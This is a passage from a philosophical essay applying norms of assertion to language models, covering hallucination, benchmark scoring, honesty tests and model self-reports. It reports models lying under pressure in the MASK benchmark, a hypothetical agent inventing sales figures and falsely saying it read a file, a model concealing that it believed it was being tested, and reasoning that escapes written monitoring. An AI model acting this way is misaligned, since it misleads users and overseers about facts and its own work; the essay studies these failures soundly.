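Mallory's fictionalism belongs in the first row, although we could still grade the character within the game. Proto-assertion falls somewhere between the last two rows, because a chatbot might meet enough conditions for us to correct it but not enough for us to excuse it.

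The third row is hard to combine with Butlin and Viebahn's account. If a speaker must be open to sanction to assert anything, then a chatbot that nobody can sanction makes no assertions, exempt or otherwise. To treat it as exempt, we need a view that lets a norm apply to something that cannot be held responsible for breaking it. Jim's case makes this plausible for people. After his stroke he takes every cup of coffee for soup, and he does seem to assert that his coffee is soup.

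The answer in the fourth row would depend on the source of the chatbot's error. If the airline had given the chatbot an outdated policy and no sign of a change, its position would resemble that of the trainee doctor with the misleading textbook. If the chatbot had access to the correct page and contradicted it, it would be more like the cat owner who skimmed her neighbour's message. But these comparisons establish only how good the chatbot's information was. Secondary correctness also requires the chatbot to take itself to be complying with the norm, or at least, on the weaker version suggested by the case of the child, to answer as it does because of that information.

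### When nobody is to blame

Nickel allows that responsibility for artificial speech may lie "with nobody at all". Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It arises when a program causes harm but cannot bear responsibility for it, and the company that made it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen that particular output. According to Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode's incorrect*, the Munich court raised a similar worry about a "protection gap". If Google were not responsible for its AI summaries, the two publishers would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had not made the false claims.

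This is a good reason to give the publishers a legal remedy, but it does not show that Google asserted anything. People, like machines, can say false things without anyone being at fault. Nobody was to blame for what the cat owner told her friend, except the thieves who made it false, and we do not usually think that someone else must therefore have been at fault.

Unlike the cat owner's error, chatbot errors are predictable in aggregate. She had no reason to expect a burglary, but OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would sometimes invent things, even if it could not have predicted the sentence about Walters. This may be a reason to make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they have been. The Georgia court would not read such a rule into the law of negligence, but a legislature could adopt one. Companies would then owe compensation for some false outputs, and nobody would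 have to decide whether the chatbot, the company or neither had made an assertion.

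## A language model gives a wrong answer to a factual question

Suppose a woman asks a language model when the road bridge in her town opened, and it answers, "It opened in 1912." The bridge opened in 1921. If the answer is an assertion at all, it breaks both the knowledge norm and the truth norm. But the model could have arrived at the wrong year in very different ways:

- A copied misprint: the town's website misprinted the year, and every other page about the bridge repeated the mistake. The model learned the wrong date from the only sources there were.
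- A guess: none of the model's training data gives the date. Most bridges of this kind in the region opened in about 1912, so the model fills the gap with that year, and would do so however often anyone asked.
- An ignored conflict: the training data gives several dates. If someone repeats the question, the model answers 1912, then 1921, then 1915. This time it states 1912 as a plain fact.

Conflicting answers are easy to find. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in autumn, when his birthday falls.

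They also explain why models guess. They compare the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, with sorting statements into valid ones and errors. We can use any model as a sorter by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least

2 × (its sorting error rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − (a measure of miscalibration).

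For any birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is small, and the first stage of training tends to keep the third small too. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate many false ones, even if its training data contained no mistakes. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so the model must learn each one separately. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The opening date of a minor bridge is a similar kind of fact.

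Later training can change this. OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

### What a right-or-wrong score leaves out

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. "It opened in 1912" scores zero whether the model copied a misprint, guessed or ignored conflicting evidence. "I don't know" also scores zero, although a speaker who declines to answer breaks no norm of assertion. If most local bridges had opened in 1921, the guess would have been right and scored a point.

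When a test gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model never does better by abstaining, because some possible answer always has at least a small chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give it less credit than it gives a fair answer that contains factual errors.

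A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

By the usual measure, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

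### Belief, support and reliability

A person who reasonably thinks she is complying with a norm of assertion usually has good evidence and is a good judge of such matters. In a language model, these features can occur separately, so the second grade could assess belief (what the model itself takes to be true), support (what the information available to it supports), or reliability (whether the disposition that produced the answer is reliable).

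We can test for belief without introspection by looking at how the model answers related questions. If it gives 1912 whenever someone asks a neutral question, and also uses that date to work out how old the bridge was in 1950, then it takes 1912 to be the year in at least a practical sense. We would need introspection only if we relied on the model's own account of what it believes or how sure it is. But this standard for belief is too low. The guessing model meets it because it gives the same year every time, and so would a careless speaker who felt certain. DeRose also requires more under the knowledge norm, since the speaker must think that she *knows*.

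To judge support, we need to know what the training data and the conversation contained, and how probable they made the answer. *Innovation* (2026) describes Kalai and Santosh Vempala's mathematical framework, in which a "fact" is a statement in the source documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia. If the misprint were all Wikipedia had about the date, "1912" would not be a hallucination, but the true answer would be. Support therefore differs from truth, as it should if we want to use it for a second grade.

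However, a model can have information without using it, like the girl who saw the fake apple but mentioned it only to stop her brother crying. So the model should also give its answer because of the information. Researchers could check this, again without asking the model to introspect, by changing the date in the documents and seeing whether the answer changes.

Measuring a model's reliability requires many answers that it produced in the same way, and a count of how many were right. It is hard to decide which answers were produced in the same way. A model might be right about most dates, about half the dates of local bridges, and about very few dates that its training data never mentioned. Reliability alone also does not make it reasonable to speak, as Mr Truetemp's case showed.

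| How the model came to answer "1912" | Belief | Support | Reliability | Right-or-wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It copied a misprint | Yes | Yes | Yes, if sources like these are usually right | 0 |
| It guessed a typical year | Yes, if consistent answers are enough | No | No | 0 |
| It ignored a conflict | No | No | No | 0 |

Support seems the best of the three, provided it explains the answer. It corresponds to the weakened form of secondary correctness that suited the child who mistook a fake apple for a real one, and it excuses the copied misprint but not the guess. Reliability suits grading a model better than grading a single answer. These verdicts come from applying DeRose's distinction to an invented case, not from experiments.

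DeVilling (2025) defends a similar approach in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that we can judge whether a model's output is as confident as the system's evidence warrants without attributing mental states to the model. This lets us grade the answer, but it does not show that the model is the kind of thing we can blame or excuse.

### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system should have been able to understand this.

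They reached this definition by starting from a simpler aim, that AI systems should not say false things, and adjusting it twice. First, the people who enforce a standard do not always know what is false, so the standard has to cover statements that are too *likely* to be false. Second, the system cannot always detect falsehoods either, and they think it would be unfair to penalise it for making a statement if all the information suggested that the statement was true. In DeRose's terms, truth is the primary standard, and the absence of negligence works like an excuse.

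Evans and colleagues would judge whether a statement is negligent by considering what information the system had, how well AI systems of the time could understand the topic, and the field's standards of evidence. They would not consider why the system made the statement. The copied misprint is not negligent if there was good reason to trust the town's website. If the developer had given the model the wrong date, the developer could be responsible. The ignored conflict looks negligent because a system can feasibly detect that its answers disagree.

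The guess is harder to classify because the verdict depends on whether AI systems of the time can detect when their training data does not answer a question. A guess that was excusable in 2021 might be negligent now, and Evans and colleagues intended standards to rise in this way. Their standard also differs here from secondary correctness, because a poor model may be unable to detect that it is guessing, yet its answer can still be negligent if other systems of its time could have detected this. This is more like the legal test of reasonable care in Moffatt's case.

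Evans and colleagues considered requiring honesty instead. As they define it, an honest system asserts only what it believes, and a truthful one mostly avoids asserting what is false. They preferred truthfulness for three main reasons:

- It is hard to establish what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything. A developer who wanted a system that could lie without detection might build one whose workings nobody could interpret.
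- A system can satisfy a rule of honesty by coming to believe falsehoods. If training rewards both honesty and a profitable false claim, the result may be a system that believes the claim. They call this "strategic delusion".
- It may be unclear which system is speaking. A company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false. Similarly, a network of AI systems could produce a falsehood although no identifiable part of it contradicted its own beliefs.

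The point about networks is persuasive. Air Canada's chatbot may have had no belief about refunds, while another page of the same website gave the correct rule. But a truthfulness standard requires somebody to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the institutions that do this. On questions that evaluators cannot settle, they suggest penalising overconfident claims while allowing any view that a system states with suitable caution. They also think checks for honesty could form part of a truthfulness standard, but not all of it.

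### Separating honesty from accuracy

Researchers have since built tests that measure honesty separately from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that developers often present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes a model that merely knows more appear more honest. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples and compares what a model says under pressure, what it believes, and what is true.

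In one example, the researchers give the model a task in which a false figure for the 2020 US poverty rate, which was 11.4%, would be useful. They then ask about the rate three times in neutral terms. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, though for yes-or-no claims the researchers also ask two indirect questions as a check. Another language model extracts the claim from each response. What the model said in the first task counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and the belief counts as inaccurate if it is false, whether or not the model lied.

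*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later study that uses the benchmark, lists its six kinds of pressure, including requests to make up statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and maintain an earlier false claim.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among the ten whose rates of lying they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the results show that a more accurate model can be less honest.

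The method infers belief from consistent behaviour rather than introspection, which partly answers the objection that nobody can tell what an AI system believes. It does not rule out strategic delusion, because a model whose training made it give the profitable false figure even in neutral conversation would count as honest but inaccurate. The researchers also build the intention to mislead into the scenarios instead of testing for it in each response.

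A more important limitation in the bridge case is that MASK measures only honesty, the first of the three candidates, so it distinguishes lies from mistakes but not reasonable mistakes from careless ones. It classes both a model that copied a misprint and a model that guesses consistently as honest but inaccurate. It records a model that gives a different year each time as having "no belief". This category is separate from lying, so it does not lower the honesty score.

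### Can models tell what they know?

A model can take account of its uncertainty only if it has some usable signal of which of its answers are likely to be right. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, are evidence of such a signal. After the first stage of training, the model was well calibrated, meaning its confidence in an answer closely matched how often such answers were right. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards some responses over others.

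In a more direct test in the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, then showed it both answers and asked whether they were consistent. They kept the first answer if the model judged them consistent and otherwise counted it as abstaining. The table compares the results with the models' ordinary answers. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors, and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

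| Model | Right, ordinary answers | Wrong, ordinary answers | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and about a seventh of the right ones. Many of the wrong answers were evidently like the ignored conflict, since asking again revealed the uncertainty. The remaining errors are more like the copied misprint or the consistent guess. The check doesn't require introspection, because the model only has to compare two pieces of text.

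GPT-5-mini's results suggest that models can sometimes identify questions they would get wrong, even without such a check. When instructed always to make its best guess, it answered almost every question, and the share it got right rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its accuracy on the questions it had originally answered stayed about the same, only about 9% of its extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the original ones, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

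But a well-calibrated model can still mislead people. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so users cannot tell that 15 are wrong. In a more extreme example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. The norms of assertion apply to what a speaker says, and calibration describes only the confidence behind it.

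### Making wrong answers expensive

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a threshold such as 75%. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

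*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

On average, the model gains by answering when its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*, and loses when *p* is less.

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, while the 2026 version gives 3. A model would have good reason to trust the 2025 paper, but the correct formula appears near the misprint, and checking it takes one division. A model that had read the whole passage and still answered "2" would have poor support for its answer, and Evans and colleagues would probably call it negligent.

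Suppose two models each answer 100 questions under this published rule. One is 90% confident in every answer, the other is 60% confident, and both are perfectly calibrated.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 − 30 = 60 |
| 60% confident | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 − 120 = −60 |

The model with 60% confidence would have scored zero by abstaining every time. Under a right-or-wrong score, it gains 60 points by answering.

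We can also sort the 200 answers by DeRose's two grades, though Kalai and colleagues do not. Using the truth norm, we count an answer as primarily correct if it is true, and as secondarily correct if the model's confidence was above the announced threshold.

| | Secondarily correct | Not secondarily correct |
|---|---|---|
| Primarily correct (true) | 90 answers, from the 90% model | 60 answers, from the 60% model |
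| Not primarily correct (false) | 10 answers, from the 90% model | 40 answers, from the 60% model |

The more confident model's ten false answers would be blameless falsehoods if a model could deserve blame. The other model's 60 true answers are like the legal pass by the quarterback who had no idea where the line was.

The scoring rule deducts three points for each of the ten blameless falsehoods, the same as for each of the 40 careless ones, and gives the 60 lucky answers full marks, so it does not itself award the second grade. Excuses don't affect the score, just as they don't affect the referee's decision to penalise Toby. The rule discourages carelessness by making it lose points over many answers, so the total measures the model's policy rather than any particular answer.

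Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that answers when its chance of being right is above a given threshold and abstains otherwise, without having to say "I am 90% sure". Evaluators can measure behavioral calibration by changing the threshold and checking whether the model answers or abstains.

The 2026 run of this test used an equivalent version that gives partial credit for abstaining. The four models in the table of repeated answers abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores under the penalty version of the rule unless they used the consistency check. A negative score means that the share of right answers, among those the model gave, was below the threshold. So when instructed to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, the models without the check gave answers that were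 right less than 75% of the time. They had some ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they were overconfident. Newer models may do better.

### Lottery claims score almost full marks

A model could score perfectly under this rule and still constantly break the knowledge norm. Suppose someone asks it whether a particular ticket won a fair lottery with a million tickets. With a penalty of 3, the expected score for "That ticket did not win" is 0.999999 − 0.000003, or 0.999996, so the rule strongly favors that answer. But under the knowledge norm, the same remark between friends was neither primarily nor secondarily correct.

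A higher threshold does not remove the conflict. With *t* = 0.9999, a wrong answer loses 9,999 points, and the expected score for the lottery claim is still about 0.99. For any threshold short of certainty, there is a lottery large enough to give the claim a positive expected score. The rule therefore encourages models to follow the version of the justification norm that requires only a high enough probability.

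The knowledge norm would also change how we sort the 200 answers. Suppose the 90% model's confidence came from odds alone, as when we expect to draw a red ball from an urn because 90 of its 100 balls are red. It would know none of its answers and have no good reason to think it did, so all 200 answers would fail in both the primary and secondary senses. Another model with a 90% success rate might have excellent sources for all 100 answers, know 90 of them, and be wrong about ten because of misprints it had no reason to suspect. Both models would score 60, but under the knowledge norm only the second model's answers could be correct in either sense. We would have to look at the support for the answers to tell the models apart.

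A defender of the scoring rule can reply that test answers are not ordinary assertions. A quiz contestant who says "1912" is not vouching for the date, and everyone knows that the rules allow her to guess. Similarly, a reader who has seen the announced threshold knows how to interpret the model's "1912". This is a good defence of the rule as a way of testing models, but it does not extend to the woman who asked about her bridge, since she has not set a threshold and will take a plain answer as an ordinary assertion. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold.

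For her, the best answer might be "It probably opened in 1912." The model could know that this is probable without knowing the date, just as the friend can know that a ticket almost certainly lost. Similarly, DeVilling recommends that models state an answer outright only when they are more than 90% confident in it, and qualify the rest. This would help with the bridge but not with the lottery, where the odds are far above 90%. The scoring rule has no separate mark for a qualified answer, because it counts every response as right, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy", though they think it is better than sorting answers only into right and wrong.

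## A language model misdescribes how it did a sum

A model can get facts about the world wrong, such as the date of a bridge, but it can also answer a question correctly and then give a false description of itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by the AI company Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But when the researchers traced the model's internal activity, they found that it had reached 95 by a different method.

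If the explanation was an assertion, it broke the knowledge norm and the truth norm. It is harder to decide whether the model deserves an excuse. The date of a bridge is in books and on websites, but the model may have had no way to observe how it did the sum.

### Tracing the sum

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one by one explains little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model, with 30 million "features" in place of the original neurons. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features had influenced one another and the answer.

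For 36 + 59, the graph showed two routes running side by side:

- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to one for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which led to one for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers redrew the graph for the conversation in which the model went on to explain how it got its answer, and the same features had led to that answer.

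A graph of an imitation may not match the original, so the researchers also intervened in the original model. In one test, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model had to add the same two numbers, 36 and 59, to get the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the table entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

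Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation was false because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and the people who wrote those had mostly carried the 1. It learned to add through many small adjustments that made its answers more accurate, and the resulting method didn't have to resemble one that people use.

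### How secure is the finding?

The evidence for the two routes is stronger than the evidence that the model did no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small part of what the model does, so they could have missed a third route.

Other researchers have more general doubts about the method. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers began to study networks through a second, approximating model because they misread some early evidence, and that they can understand most of the original neurons directly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, features have also turned out vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God", for example, might respond to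 any awe-inspiring text. This vagueness is less of a worry for addition, because Lindsey and colleagues could plot how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The model's explanation was also partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 using something like a memorised table, as a schoolchild does. The graph does not support the rest of the explanation, in which the model carried a 1 and then added the tens.

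Perhaps the model treated "How did you get that?" as a request to show that 95 was correct. Someone who recognises at a glance that a sum comes to 95 may answer the same question by working it through on paper. But she would normally say "You add the ones", or admit that she had simply recognised the answer. The model's answer was "I added the ones", which is a claim about what happened.

### What models can detect in themselves

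One wrong explanation does not show that models can never observe their own activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, reports experiments on this question and uses a strict definition of introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. The dependence must also be internal, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier words does not qualify. Finally, the model must have registered the state before describing it.

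The experimenters recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "bread" produces in a model, and subtracted the average pattern for other words. They then told the model that they might plant a thought in its activity, added the pattern for one of 50 words, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept on about 20% of trials. When the experimenters planted nothing, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials.

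These figures make a positive report much better evidence than a negative one. Suppose we plant a concept in 100 trials and nothing in another 100. The model correctly reports about 20 concepts and invents none. If it says "I notice nothing" in all the other trials, it is wrong in 80 cases out of 180. (Some of its actual failures took other forms.)

To check whether planting a concept simply made the model more inclined to say yes, the experimenters asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Planting concepts did not produce more yeses. But the ability depends heavily on the set-up. When they asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining about planted thoughts, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. Even a successful report may contain inventions. A model that correctly noticed a planted concept also called it "overly intense", which nothing in the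 experiment could confirm. Researchers have since reproduced the effect in large open-source models, which can often detect that something is odd without being able to identify it. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words like "apple".

In another experiment, researchers inserted a random word into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually replied that it was an accident. But if they had also planted the word's pattern in the model's activity just before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it. Planting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect. The model's answer apparently depended on a record of what it had been about to say, which the researchers had falsified by planting the pattern.

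Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), however, found no special access when they tested 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They compared what each model said about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, with the probabilities it gave those sentences. If models could consult their own probabilities, each model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, since a model might sometimes notice a large, artificial disturbance but have no access to ordinary processing, such as judging grammar or adding two numbers.

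### Reading the activity from outside

By 2026 researchers could learn some things about a model's activity without asking the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the pattern. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

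The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so a description can be useful to the second copy even if it misleads a human reader. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined, and recommends checking them by other means. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may leave out more of what it did.

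Another 2026 result may help explain why a model can report some things and not others. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, Anthropic's researchers found a small "workspace" of concepts that a model can put into words and uses in multi-step reasoning. Other processing is more automatic. If the two routes to 95 are automatic, the model could report the answer but not the routes. This is a guess, since the two studies used different methods and tasks.

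### People who give false reasons for their choices

People also sincerely misdescribe what goes on in their own minds. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they gave the knit or the sheerness as their reason, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

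In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a similar effect, which they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and handed them the chosen photograph to explain their choice. On some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had.

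Most of us would excuse these people. The shopper had no reason to suspect the stockings were identical, and people seldom contradict her explanations of her own choices. She reasonably thinks she knows why she chose as she did, so her false explanation is secondarily correct. The excuse is weaker if she is a psychologist who lectures on Nisbett and Wilson's work. She still can't observe the effect of position, but she has good reason to say "I think it was the knit, though people are often wrong about this."

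Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain their choices often rely on a general theory about why people choose things. Claude's explanation seems to have come from a similar source, a theory about how people add 36 and 59 to get 95. The shopper is a person, so a theory about people can apply to her. Similarly, a schoolchild who has learned to carry will usually be right if she says she carried the 1, even if she is reconstructing what she must have done. But the theory Claude picked up from its training data is also about people, so it may not describe how Claude adds.

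The model that accepted a planted word is more like the man who mistook film-set foam for snow. Its record of what it had been about to say is normally reliable, and it had no sign that anyone had tampered with that record. So it had something like an excuse for claiming that it had meant the word. The excuse does not cover the reason it then gave for choosing the word, because nobody had planted a reason.

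### Three kinds of self-report

The three candidates for a model's second grade, belief, support and reliability, give different results for different self-reports.

| What the report is about | Example | How others can check it | Belief | Support | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript | "I read the sales file" | Read the transcript | Its answers and later actions usually show it | The transcript, which the model also has | Easy to measure |
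| A measurable tendency | "I often get local dates wrong" | Ask many such questions | Consistent answers show it | Test results, and perhaps an internal signal | Measurable, and varies with the task |
| Internal computation | "I carried the 1" | Trace the activity | Consistent answers may only repeat a textbook | Mostly texts about how people do it | Poor where researchers have checked |

Suppose a model working on a company's accounts looks for a sales file, gets an error because the file is missing, and makes up some figures. It then tells the user, "I read the sales file." The error message is in the transcript, so the model needs no introspection to see that this is false, and it has no excuse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists this kind of failure, under the heading of misleading users, among those the company tests for. If the company's software had instead returned last year's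 file under this year's name, with no sign of the mistake, the model's claim to have used this year's figures would be a blameless falsehood, or as close to one as a model can come.

Reports about tendencies are harder for the model to check, because one conversation contains little evidence of how it behaves in general. The model may still have a useful signal. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. It did not recognise the name and said that it could not tell. They found that features for being unable to answer are active by default, and that features for a known answer switch them off when the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan. When they strengthened the known-answer features, the model named a sport for Batkin, apparently at random. Its "I can't tell" therefore depended at least partly on whether it recognised the name.

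*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) found a similar dependence in models trained to predict their own behaviour. On simple tasks, a model predicted itself better than a second model did, even though the second had been trained on the first one's behaviour. When the researchers changed the model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. They could not get the same results on more complex tasks.

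These experiments suggest that we can test whether a model's report is usable evidence by changing what it describes and seeing whether the report changes too. If we restore the missing file, a careful model will stop reporting it missing. If we train a model to behave differently, its predictions about its behavior may change too. For the sum, we would have to make the model add by a different method and then ask it to explain how it got the answer. If it still described carrying the 1, its explanation would be evidence of what it had learned about addition, but not of how it had reached 95.

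This is a particular problem for the belief grade. If we asked the model a hundred times how it added the numbers, it might describe carrying every time. By the standard we used for the bridge, it would then believe that it had carried the 1, and its explanation would count as honest. The explanation may be honest, but the answers would be consistent because the textbook method never varies, so their consistency is no reason to excuse the error.

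### Does a speaker without access need an excuse?

One objection is that the model had no access to how it did the sum, so it had nothing to get right or wrong, and there is nothing to excuse. On this view the model is exempt, like the stroke patient who mistakes every cup of coffee for soup.

Lack of access to a fact is a good reason not to blame someone for failing to *know* it, but it doesn't entitle her to say whatever she likes about it. Suppose a passer-by asks a man blind from birth what colour a parked car is, and he says "Red" because many cars are red. We shouldn't blame him for not seeing the car, but we can criticise him for answering, because he knows he can't see colours and could have said so. He would be exempt only if he couldn't recognise his limits or couldn't stop himself from answering, which may be true of the stroke patient.

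A language model can say "I can't tell how I did that," but it is less clear whether it has good evidence that this is true. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, five months before it published the addition study, so the model could not have learned from that study that its explanation was wrong. The psychological research on false reasons was much older, but it is about people. Haiku's excuse is therefore fairly good by the standards of its time. A model trained on the later studies has a weaker excuse, just as the psychologist has a weaker excuse than the ordinary shopper.

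We could test whether a model has this evidence without asking it to introspect. In one conversation, we ask whether language models can accurately describe how they do arithmetic. If the model replies that they often can't, and cites the research, we give it a sum in a new conversation and ask how it got the answer. If it then says "I carried the 1" without qualification, it has ignored evidence it can state, like the man who read the notice about artificial snow and still told his wife that it had snowed.

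Under Kelp and Simion's proviso, ignorance excuses a violation only if the ignorance is blameless. This seems to excuse models too easily, because a model does not choose what it trains on. If its developer left out the research on false self-reports, or rewarded it for confident explanations whether or not they were true, the model could not have prevented its ignorance. The developer might be to blame, as Evans and colleagues suggest for a model given a wrong date, but the model would have an excuse for nearly everything it said about itself.

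The proviso still applies to what a model does within a conversation, because the model can reread the transcript before reporting that it used a file. If it has a tool that describes its own activity, it can consult the tool before explaining a sum, and its explanation is then a report on something in the transcript. As such tools improve, a model that has one and doesn't use it will look less like the blind man, because it could have checked.

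The hedged answer is also easy to give. The model could say, "The usual method is to add the ones and carry, but I can't tell whether I did it that way." It can know both of these things without observing anything inside itself. The qualification doesn't hinder a user who only wants to check the arithmetic, and it keeps a user who wants to know how models add from forming a false belief.

### Must the model have access to its reasons?

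Whether this kind of support is enough for a second grade depends on an older dispute about justification. Internalists hold that a person's belief is justified only if she has access to what justifies it. Externalists deny this. According to reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer knows nothing about the process.

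Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models can have only externalist justification, because they pass on information from reliable sources but have no access to the reasons that make it well founded. Hila regards this as a real but lower kind of knowledge, and reserves the higher kind for those who can reflect on why a claim is true. DeRose's condition for secondary correctness, that the speaker reasonably thinks she is complying with the norm, seems to require reflection. If it does, and if Hila is right about models, no answer from a model is secondarily correct, however good its sources.

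The externalist standard is more useful for grading because it distinguishes cases that the internalist standard, as Hila applies it, treats alike. When a model correctly dates a famous battle, its answer can be traced back through books and historians to the event. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the 1, no such chain connected its answer to how it had done the sum. Its training data was a reliable source on how people add, but not on how the model itself does. Under the externalist standard, then, only the date is well supported, although the model has no access to the underlying process in either case.

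Hila also points out that people lack access to some of their own processing. A person may be able to see how the steps of an equation are justified, but she can't observe how her visual system produces colours. She can learn that by studying vision. Similarly, a model could learn from the addition study that models like it may estimate the size of a sum and its last digit separately. If it then described its method in those terms, with suitable caution, its answer would be well supported. The answer would rest on a published study rather than introspection, but no norm of assertion requires introspection.

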